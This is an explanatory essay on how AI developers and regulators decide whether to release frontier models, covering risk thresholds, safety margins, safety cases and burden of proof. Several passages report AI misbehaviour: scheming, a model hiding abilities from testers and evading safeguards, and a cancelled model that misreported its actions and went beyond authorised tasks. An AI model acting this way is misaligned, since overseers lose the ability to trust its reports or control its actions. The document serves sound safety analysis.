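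As for the third condition, reviewers may not notice a flaw in computer code or subtly false medical advice, whereas a fatal car crash is hard to miss. If reviewers catch only a fifth of a model's failures, a tester needs five times as many clean trials to support the same claim. If nobody knows what fraction they catch, testers can't use the clean record to put an upper limit on the true failure rate.

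Safeguards can also hide the evidence. Salako and Muhammad point out that when a car's monitor intervenes, a safe outcome doesn't show that the intervention was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. A developer whose filter blocks a suspicious request has the same problem, and usually knows much less about what the user would have done next.

Some failures will appear only in use, because users send far more requests than any test includes. A service that handles 100 million requests a day receives 3 million in about 43 minutes. A developer could test a model on 3 million prompts without seeing a failure, and still see dozens of failures on the first day. If such failures are minor, the developer can limit the damage by increasing use in stages.

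## Risk thresholds, safety margins and confidence in a safety case

Testing gives a developer some idea of how often a model fails, but to decide on a release it also needs a limit on how much risk to accept. A *risk threshold* is a stated level of risk above which a developer may not release a system. The clearest kind sets a maximum probability for each level of severity:

$$P(\text{harm of severity } s \text{ or worse within a year})\ \le\ p_{\max}(s)$$

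Here *s* could be a number of deaths or a sum of money. Unlike a limit on expected deaths, this kind of threshold can treat large accidents more strictly than small ones. In an earlier example, a 1-in-100 chance of ten deaths and a 1-in-100,000 chance of 10,000 deaths had the same expected toll. A regulator could allow the first risk and forbid the second by capping the annual probability of an accident that kills at least ten people at 1 in 50, and of one that kills at least 10,000 at 1 in a million.

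### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Ziosi and colleagues give two examples from older industries. In US aviation, the limit mentioned earlier is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, where "catastrophic" means that the plane can't keep flying and land safely. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between limits like these, safety engineers usually require the risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so an operator must keep making improvements until the cost of the next one would be out of proportion to its benefit. The limits are judgments about what society will tolerate.

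Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour by watching planes fly, so engineers calculate it. In the nuclear industry, analysts use a *fault tree* to trace an accident back to its possible causes, and an *event tree* to follow what could happen after an initial failure. Suppose a plane has three backup systems that fail independently, each in one flight hour out of 1,000. The chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. This calculation works because engineers know how the parts fit together, can test each part, and have grounds for treating the failures as independent. A language model has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates.

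### Limits on ability instead of risk

AI developers mostly use *capability thresholds*, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta treats its thresholds as points at which to withhold a model or halt its development, while Anthropic and OpenAI attach specific safeguards to each level.

The best argument for this approach is that developers can test an AI system's abilities before release, but they can't test the whole chain of events that leads to harm. Estimates of even the better-understood cyber risks can differ by more than a factor of ten. If a limit is set on a number that nobody can check, a developer could easily claim to meet it.

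A model's risk depends on who can use it as well as on its capabilities. Suppose a model stays just below its capability threshold and gives each malicious user a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With ten malicious users, the yearly risk is about one in 10,000. With 1,000, it is about one in 100, even though the model's test scores are the same. The 1-in-100,000 figure is also uncertain, because it depends on whether the experts put the threshold in the right place. Even a model above the threshold, however, may pose little risk if only a few trusted partners can use it.

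Capability thresholds also miss harms that don't depend on how capable a model is. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, which performance tests may not reveal.

Some researchers want developers to set a risk threshold first and derive capability thresholds from it. A developer would set the maximum acceptable probability of a given harm, model the ways the harm could happen, and work backwards to the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. The link between capability and harm would still be uncertain, but outsiders could see what the developer had assumed about it.

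### What developers had committed to by late 2025

Few developers had published anything like this when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best policy in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%.

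None of the 12 policies specified both the probability and the severity of harm that the company would accept. OpenAI's policy counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it caused economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's policy set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A chemical attack that killed 500 people would be above xAI's threshold but below OpenAI's, and neither company said what probability of such an attack it would tolerate.

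The companies also left the link between ability and risk largely unexplained. Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments that pair each level of model ability with the level of safeguards it requires. No company gave a justification in advance for why its pairs would keep the remaining risk below its stated tolerance. None set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as allowing at most 1% of attempts to bypass them to succeed. Ten of the 12 said little or nothing about tracking changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled, which can raise the risk even if the model stays the same.

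The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. They also depend on a demanding standard that one of the assessors had helped to develop, based on practice in industries like aviation and nuclear power. The assessors' organisation, SaferAI, had contributed to the policy of G42, which came third. Anyone can check the finding about probability and severity by reading the policies, so it is less open to this criticism than the percentages.

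Vague commitments can also suit a company, because a promise to prevent "meaningful uplift" to attackers is harder to break than one that includes a number. Under California's SB-53, large developers must publish their frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of them.

### Risks accepted one at a time

A model can pass every individual threshold and still be too dangerous overall. Suppose a developer considers five kinds of catastrophe and accepts each if its yearly probability is below 1 in 10,000. If each has a probability of 0.8 in 10,000 and the risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one is about 4 in 10,000, four times the limit for any one of them.

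If the risks are related, the total could be lower, but it must be between 0.8 and 4 in 10,000. A lower total doesn't necessarily mean the system is safer, because a single event, such as the theft of the model's weights, could lead to several of the harms at once. A catastrophe would then be less likely than if the risks were independent, but more severe.

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' policies deal mainly with individual risks and often leave out how to judge the total risk. Other industries have methods for this, such as adding up weighted risks or accepting an increase in one risk if the operator has reduced another by at least as much. Both methods require a common scale, and nobody has agreed on one for harms as different as those from AI.

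Risks also add up across developers and over time. Many companies assess *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds relative to a baseline such as a rival's model. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases can raise the risk by a factor of 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6, even though every release passed. Ziosi and colleagues report the concern that relying on marginal risk could hide a gradual rise in absolute risk. Marginal risk is useful for measuring what one release changes, but a developer also needs a fixed baseline to measure how far the total has moved.

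### What the EU Code requires

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that AI companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of each *systemic risk*, roughly a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. They may express each estimate in numbers or in words such as "moderate". For each risk, they must then define measurable tiers based on capabilities and, optionally, other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Companies may use other criteria for some risks that don't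 suit tiers.

Signatories must use these criteria, with a *safety margin*, to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. A safety margin is a gap between the estimated level and the permitted limit that allows for error. The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three things:

- **The sources of the risk:** the model might become more capable after the assessment, for example.
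- **The assessment:** testers might fail to bring out everything the model can do, or similar assessments might have been inaccurate in the past.
- **The safeguards:** someone might get around them, switch them off or subvert them.

A company may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. Before putting a model on the market, it must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision, details the safety margins, and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

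The Code gives no figure for acceptable risk or safety margins. Companies choose both, but they must write their criteria into a framework and confirm it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. They can revise the framework later if they record how and why. This makes it harder to change a limit unnoticed after seeing test results, although a developer may know many of those results more than two weeks before release. The Code goes further than most company policies by requiring a judgment about overall risk, but it gives no method for adding up the risks.

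### How large a margin should be

To see how a developer could choose a margin, suppose the limit on the risk of some catastrophe is 10 in 100,000 per year, and the developer's best estimate is 2 in 100,000. The developer thinks later improvements in capability could double the risk, weak testing could mean the true risk is three times the estimate, and unreliable safeguards could double it again. The true risk could also be lower than the estimate by the same factors.

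If all three errors can be at their worst together, the true risk could be 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 times the estimate. If they are independent, this is unlikely. Assume that each factor marks a 95% range, and that the errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The combined factor is then

$$k=\exp\sqrt{(\ln 2)^2+(\ln 3)^2+(\ln 2)^2}\approx 4.4$$

For the upper end of the range to stay below the limit, the estimate must be no higher than the limit divided by *k*:

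| Assumption | Combined factor *k* | Range for the true risk, per 100,000 | Highest estimate that passes, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 4.4 | 0.46 to 8.7 | 2.3 |
| Errors can all be at their worst together | 12 | 0.17 to 24 | 0.83 |

The model passes if we assume independence but fails under the second, stricter assumption. Independence is hard to defend for an advanced model, because a model that hid its abilities from testers might also be able to get around its safeguards. Under the stricter assumption, the developer would have to cut the estimated risk by more than half before release.

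An engineer who designs a bridge can load samples of steel until they break, see how much their strength varies, and set a safety margin to match. If the developer of an AI system knows no limit to the error in its risk estimate, it can't be certain that any margin is large enough. It could instead accept a small chance that the error exceeds the margin, but to calculate that chance it would need to know how likely errors of different sizes are, and under deep uncertainty it doesn't.

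The Code's mention of past accuracy suggests a partial solution. If a developer has made *n* comparable assessments, and has no reason to expect the next one to be better or worse, the chance that its next error will be larger than all the previous ones is 1/(*n* + 1). With 19 past assessments, a margin equal to the largest past error would be too small 5% of the time. The developer could use this method for capability scores by comparing its estimates before release with what users later got the model to do. The method wouldn't work for estimates of the probability of a catastrophe, because the developer never learns the true probability. It also doesn't estimate how much larger the next error might be.

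A margin gives even less protection against a danger that nobody has thought of, because it multiplies the estimate, while an overlooked danger adds risk that the estimate leaves out. Suppose the threshold is 10 in 100,000 and the developer brings its estimate down to 0.5 in 100,000, which passes even with a margin of 12, but has missed a route to harm that adds 20 in 100,000. Only a margin above 20 would have stopped the release, and the developer could not have worked out that number from its original estimate.

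A margin on a capability threshold is also hard to convert into a reduction in risk. If the threshold is a score of 60% on a test and the model scores 50%, its risk could be half the risk at the threshold or a hundredth of it, depending on how ability translates into harm. Choosing a margin under this uncertainty is a judgment about precaution, because it means deciding how many safe models to delay in order to stop a dangerous one. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often include no margin.

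### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A risk limit and a safety margin apply to an estimate of risk, and somebody also has to judge the argument behind that estimate. Safety engineers often divide a safety case, the structured argument for a system's safety, into three elements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *claim* as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, *evidence* as material that establishes facts, and an *argument* as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

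Traditional safety cases assume that engineers designed the system to a specification and understand how it can fail. Lee and colleagues point out that developers instead discover many of a model's abilities after training it. If a company builds a product on another company's model, its safety case can also become outdated if the supplier changes the model.

A reason to doubt part of a safety case is called a *defeater*. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. Suppose a developer claims that staff can take a model offline within a day, and offers a successful drill as evidence. A *rebutting* defeater contradicts the claim, as a record of slow shutdowns would. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as an error in the drill's recorded timings. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt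 that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, staff who are quick in a drill may hesitate to switch off a real product with millions of users.

Barrett and colleagues studied these questions with *Assurance 2.0*, a method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It has three stages:

1. The developer builds an argument in which each step follows logically from the one before, and checks that the evidence is strong enough.
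2. The developer and its critics look for defeaters. The developer then answers them or changes the system or the argument.
3. The developer records any remaining doubts and decides whether they are small enough to accept.

### Seven doubts in one small argument

The team applied the method to a hypothetical safety case for the claim that releasing an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Testers can't check in advance for kinds of cyberattack that nobody has seen before, so in the safety case the developer promised to detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days.

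The promise depends on three claims. Each needs good evidence and a *side-claim*, an assumption that makes the evidence relevant, such as that a drill resembled real conditions. Barrett and colleagues gave every element an illustrative probability:

| Claim | Evidence supports it | Side-claim holds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
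| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Staff take the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A seventh element, with a probability of 0.8, is the assumption that each step starts as soon as the last one ends. If the elements are independent, confidence in the seven-day promise is

$$0.48\times 0.81\times 0.56\times 0.8\approx 0.17$$

Assurance 2.0 also has a more cautious calculation, which adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one. The doubts here add up to 1.5, so it gives a confidence of zero.

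If the doubt is spread evenly, each of the seven elements would need a probability of about 99.3% for the argument to reach 95% confidence by either method. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely hard to achieve, and a full safety case has many more elements. Even 95% confidence would be far too low to meet the limit of one in ten million per year in Buhl and colleagues' example. If a flawed argument means a yearly risk of one in 10,000, the chance of a flaw must be below one in 1,000 to meet that limit. With the doubt again spread evenly, each of the seven elements would then need a probability of about 99.99%.

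Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody should rely on the absolute numbers, for several reasons. The probabilities at the bottom of the argument are often personal judgments about an unpredictable future. The calculation treats the elements as independent, although they may all depend on the same team and budget. It also penalises thoroughness, because every added claim lowers the total, even one that only states what a shorter case had assumed. An earlier review of such methods found that some gave implausible results. In another study, 13 of 19 safety-case practitioners had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and only one had a positive view.

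A deeper problem with the seven-day promise is that the developer promised to monitor because it couldn't assess new types of attack in advance. But Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk from any remaining doubt, including doubt about whether monitoring would detect such attacks.

Comparing different versions of a case is more useful. Evidence of past attacks that went unnoticed for weeks is a defeater for the first claim, and pressure to keep the system running is a defeater for the third. With the team's illustrative numbers, answering the first defeater would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while answering the second would raise it only to 0.20, which suggests working on detection first.

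The totals are also low because the argument fails if any one of its seven elements fails. A second argument that supported the same claim in a different way could raise confidence. A developer could also make a more modest claim, such as that the chance of losses above a stated sum is below a stated percentage. It might be able to defend this more confidently than a claim that there is no unacceptable risk, and others could examine the risk threshold in the claim.

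### Safety cases written after the decision

A common objection is that a safety case can rationalise a decision executives have already made. The developer, which wants to release the model, writes the case and chooses which tests to run and how to describe the results. A polished argument may make the release look safer than a list of test results would.

Barrett and colleagues accept that people who write a safety case tend to reason towards the conclusion they want, so they propose giving people the job of attacking it. The team first looks for weaknesses itself, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who didn't work on the case then challenge it, followed by outside organisations. In one safety case for a missile defence system, outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer attributed the discovery partly to their mindset,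 since they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

This is a good reply if the challengers have enough access, time and independence. Ziosi and colleagues describe supposedly external audits in which the developer picks and pays the assessor, defines what it may examine, and may be able to block publication of bad results. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit. Criticism also has little effect if no finding could stop the release, so it helps if the developer commits beforehand to which findings would.

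### Testing the decision-maker's understanding

Even an honest and well-tested safety case is of limited use if the person relying on it doesn't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argued in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this lack of understanding is becoming more likely, because developers work under time pressure and AI systems can now write coherent documents that nobody has thought through. A good safety case is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that its writers understood the system.

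They propose two additions. The first is to explain in the safety case why the understanding it contains is good enough for the decision. This involves identifying simplifications that aren't strictly true, judging whether they are true enough, and comparing the case with knowledge from other fields. It also involves checking directly for rationalisation by looking for what the team calls "pathological coherence", in which a case seems consistent only because it leaves out awkward facts or draws the boundaries of the system too narrowly.

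The second is a personal statement by the decision-maker, covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why it is the right decision to be considering. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and say how it might need revising. In one suggested test, the decision-maker receives a plausible AI-written argument with a logical flaw. In another, they defend the case without help from an AI. The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and says whether the decision depends on it.

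The team tried the method on two scenarios. In the first, a fictional company called RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people and wants to use an AI coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. The team considered the risk of *scheming*, in which an AI secretly works against its users' intentions. Google DeepMind had published a safety case on scheming, but it covered only use inside Google and harms that reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million. The team couldn't justify the original plan, so it added controls and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence.

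The second scenario was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that predicts human extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI. The team only sketched how the method would apply to this argument. Because there was no particular system to examine, the analysis covered a general category of systems and relied more on theory and indirect evidence. The team found that the method could still identify the less well-supported parts of the argument.

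The RobotCorp result is some evidence that the method can change a decision instead of justifying it. But four people played all the roles over 12 weeks, with support from the method's developer, and they had no revenue to lose by waiting. They lacked evidence on how well the new controls would work, so they did not assess confidence in the finished case. They also wrote tests for decision-makers, but nobody took them, so it isn't known whether the tests measure understanding or whether people who pass make better decisions.

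A chief executive can't personally check every part of a safety case. Barrett and colleagues allow decision-makers to rely on other people's understanding if they can explain why that trust is justified. In a large company, the chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could show that trust is justified at every step.

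## Who must prove what when the evidence is inconclusive

However well an executive understands a safety case, the evidence may not settle whether the model is safe. The decision then depends on whether the developer may release the model by default unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or must hold it until someone shows that it is safe. This default determines who has the *burden of proof*, the job of producing convincing evidence.

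### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can make two errors: releasing a dangerous model or withholding a safe one. Let *R* be the loss from releasing a dangerous model, *W* the loss from withholding a safe one, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. If correct decisions lose nothing, releasing has an expected loss of *pR* and holding has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*W*. Holding is better when

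$$p>\frac{W}{W+R}$$

Kaivanto's example assigns a loss of 100 to withholding a safe model and 1,000 to releasing a dangerous one, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9.1%.

Someone who knows the probability *p* that a model is dangerous doesn't need a default rule for whether to release it. People use a default when they can't agree on *p*, but it still implies a view about how bad it is to release a dangerous model compared with withholding a safe one. Suppose that showing something means making people 99% sure of it. "Release unless shown dangerous" then withholds a model only if *p* is above 99%, which makes sense only if withholding a safe model is 99 times as bad as releasing a dangerous one. "Hold unless shown safe" releases a model only if *p* is below 1%, which makes sense only if releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one.

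A strict standard of proof can also make useful evidence irrelevant. Suppose 10% of models are dangerous, and a test flags 60% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. A flagged model then has a 40% chance of being dangerous, and one that passes has a 4.7% chance. With Kaivanto's losses, a developer should hold the flagged models and release the others, for an average loss of 49. But neither result meets a 99% standard of proof, so a developer following the first default releases every model, for an average loss of 100, and one following the second holds every model, for an average loss of 90.

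Who bears the burden of proof affects how much evidence is produced. A developer that may release a model unless someone proves it dangerous has little reason to run tests that might supply that proof, and outsiders often can't run them before release. This is a good argument for putting the burden on developers, since they have the model, staff and money needed for testing. However, a developer that must prove its model safe will tend to look for reassuring results.

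Developers can often choose something between the two errors by releasing a model with stricter safeguards. Suppose the safeguards cost 2 points, through extra computing and wrongly blocked requests, and halve the loss if the model is dangerous:

| Option | Loss if the model is safe | Loss if the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 1,000 |
| Release with stricter safeguards | 2 | 502 |
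| Hold | 100 | 0 |

Ordinary release is best if *p* is below 0.4%, and release with stricter safeguards is best if *p* is between 0.4% and about 16%. Above that, the developer should hold the model back. A slight suspicion of danger can therefore justify stricter safeguards even if it would not justify withholding the model.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 and was worried that it might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need its stricter protections, but it had not determined whether Opus 4 did. Its policy at the time required the protections if a model had reached the relevant capability threshold, or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. The burden of proof was therefore on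 Anthropic to show that a model didn't need the protections, and it released Opus 4 with them in place.

The protections included classifiers, AI systems that monitor prompts and answers and block a narrow range of weapons content. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. It did not try to block every workaround, or to withhold single facts that people could easily find elsewhere. It said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

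Nine months later the question was still open. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic has kept the protections, which began as a provisional precaution, and now promises to maintain or improve them, although nobody has established whether Opus 4 needed them.

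OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use a computer terminal. The company classed a model as "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High and called this a "precautionary approach". According to Fortune (2025), the resulting safeguards included refusing prompts that might be meant to help make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. OpenAI later treated its gpt-5-thinking model the same way, again without definitive evidence.

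*Risky Business*, from NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's decision to apply a precautionary default to biology as an example for other developers. But it also raised questions about whether the safeguards could prevent misuse without blocking useful work. A more critical review, *ChatGPT Agent*, pointed out that OpenAI had not clearly said whether its High-level security controls were in place, and that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that they were. The review added that OpenAI had said nothing about the risk that the agent might act against its users' intentions. The company also had not explained which default it applied to that risk.

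Both companies released their models. They chose safeguards on the assumption that the models were dangerous, but they still had to judge whether a dangerous model would be acceptable with those safeguards. That judgment matters more as models become more capable, because the harm that gets past the safeguards could be greater.

### Holding a model back

The evidence about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was less ambiguous, because testing had demonstrated its hacking ability. Anthropic didn't know how much harm attackers would do with the model, or whether safeguards could prevent it. It applied "hold unless shown safe" to public release, but not to release to its chosen partners, and planned to use what it learned to design safeguards for later models.

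In June Anthropic released two models. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Mythos 5 went first to selected partners, and that Anthropic had not designed it to be safe for general use. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, which Anthropic warned were imperfect and might sometimes interfere with legitimate work. The restriction in April had therefore led within months to a public release that depended on these safeguards.

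On 12 June the US Commerce Department overrode the company's decision, using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and said it imposed no licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the developer also needs to know what it must prove. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether 19 days off the market was too long or too short.

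In September 2026, OpenAI itself cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had done worse than its predecessor in internal tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), it was more deceptive, sometimes failing to report accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. The AI newsletter thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

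These tests didn't show that releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would cause serious harm, or how likely that was. OpenAI held the model because it had not met the company's standard. This is the "hold unless shown safe" default. OpenAI and its users also lost relatively little by holding it. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and remained available, so users missed only an upgrade, and the company hoped to train later models from the same base. *W* in the formula was therefore small, so even a low probability of danger could justify holding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as a normal one about a model that wouldn't have been good for users.

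OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and says that OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections. So OpenAI released a model with a known dangerous ability, and weeks later cancelled another because of how it behaved. These decisions are consistent if safeguards can contain a model's ability to attack computers but can't easily make up for a model that misreports its own actions. Still, doing as well as GPT-6 Astra would not have shown that the cancelled model was safe, since GPT-6 Astra was itself, according to Transformer, harder to monitor than earlier models and unusually aware of when it was being evaluated.

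### DeepSeek's conditions for downloads

DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for letting anyone download its models, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that could keep its most capable ones off the internet. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek assesses a model separately in each area and assigns it to one of three levels, which Inc. Russia describes as follows:

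| Level | Ability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best downloadable models | Standard checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best downloadable models, but below the leading closed ones | Further assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A documented safety margin |

If DeepSeek can't establish a margin for an L3 model, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. The default therefore changes from releasing a model to holding it back as the model approaches the leading closed systems.

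Approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website doesn't include approval to publish its weights, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). The company also plans to test models intended for download with its online protections switched off, because people who run their own copies can remove them. Both conditions are sensible, since test results from the protected website would be weak evidence about the safety of a copy without filters.

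The policy leaves DeepSeek a lot of discretion. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes the company's statement that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgment and an emerging international discussion. DeepSeek documents the safety margin internally, so outsiders may not be able to check it. The company has not yet withheld a model under the policy. Even so, publishing conditions is a change for the Chinese industry. Actualno cites an analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them.

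DeepSeek's levels also depend on which models other companies have released. Suppose a model can give substantial help with cyberattacks and is at L3 because only the best closed models can do the same. If another company publishes a slightly better model for download a year later, the first model falls to L1 without any new evidence that its help is harmless.

### Judging risk against rivals

Under a third default, a developer may release a model if it adds little to the risk from models already available. *R* is then only the harm the release adds. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 1,000, but attackers could cause 900 of that with a rival's model anyway. *R* falls to 100, and the threshold for holding rises from 9.1% to 50%. This is the right calculation for a developer that can't affect what its rivals do, because withholding its model would prevent only a tenth of the loss.

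A problem arises when every developer considers only the risk its own model adds. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, and attackers need only one. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 6% if any of the models is available and zero if none is. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, because the chance would stay at 6% if it alone withdrew, but the chance would fall to zero if all three did.

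The first company to release such a model can't use this argument, because its release raises the risk from zero to 6%. A relative standard is therefore strict for the first company and lenient for later ones. Once the first model is released, the higher risk becomes the baseline, which allows the gradual rise in total risk described earlier.

Comparing abilities alone can also give the wrong baseline. A rival's model may have strong filters and close monitoring. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model would then add much more risk than the comparison suggests, because attackers could run it without those safeguards. DeepSeek's L2 has this weakness, since it allows downloads of models only slightly behind closed ones.

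### Anthropic's move away from a unilateral pause

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, largely because of what rivals might do. The old policy committed it to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The new version drops that commitment and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

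Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported.

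The company also found its thresholds hard to apply. It had expected that clearly crossing one would help persuade governments and other developers to act, but the evidence stayed ambiguous, as it did for biology. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Its other reasons for the change were that governments had moved slowly and that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had described the highest level of security against theft of model weights as "currently not possible".

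Another reason, Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced a very expensive pause. Any rule has this weakness if it lets a company judge whether the company itself should face a severe consequence. Removing the consequence makes it easier for the company to be honest, but it also removes much of the point of the threshold. Another solution would be to have someone else make the judgment.

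The new policy doesn't simply adopt the relative default. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that covers the absolute risk remaining after safeguards. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, it must also explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
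- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, but if the comparison plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, meaning those able to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as necessary until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it promises to match those measures and to delay until it can. The collective action argument is weakest in these two situations, because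 no careless rival is about to take the lead. But the commitments apply only if Anthropic can establish what its competitors have, and it admits that it will often lack the information. The company also clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

### The case against relative commitments

In an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old commitment would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. They think a report that admits to a high risk but justifies the release anyway will not have the same effect. A real pause would also have been a credible signal to governments because it would have been expensive.

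Anthropic's policy change has been described partly as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards for future models and could weaken them if competitors didn't match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopted the second approach, each could wait for the others, and the total risk would rise as their models improved. The old approach would avoid this only if companies kept to it.

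There are reasons to doubt that Anthropic would have paused. Its first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version broadened this to cases where a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. They conclude that it is better for a company to be open about its constraints than to keep a commitment it won't honour, but they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return.

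Anthropic's argument assumes that rivals will carry on regardless of what it does. Its own account of its first policy gives some reason to question this. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the policy helped to inform early laws. If rivals copied its stricter commitments, some may also copy its looser ones. This doesn't show that they would copy a pause, which is far more expensive than publishing a framework.

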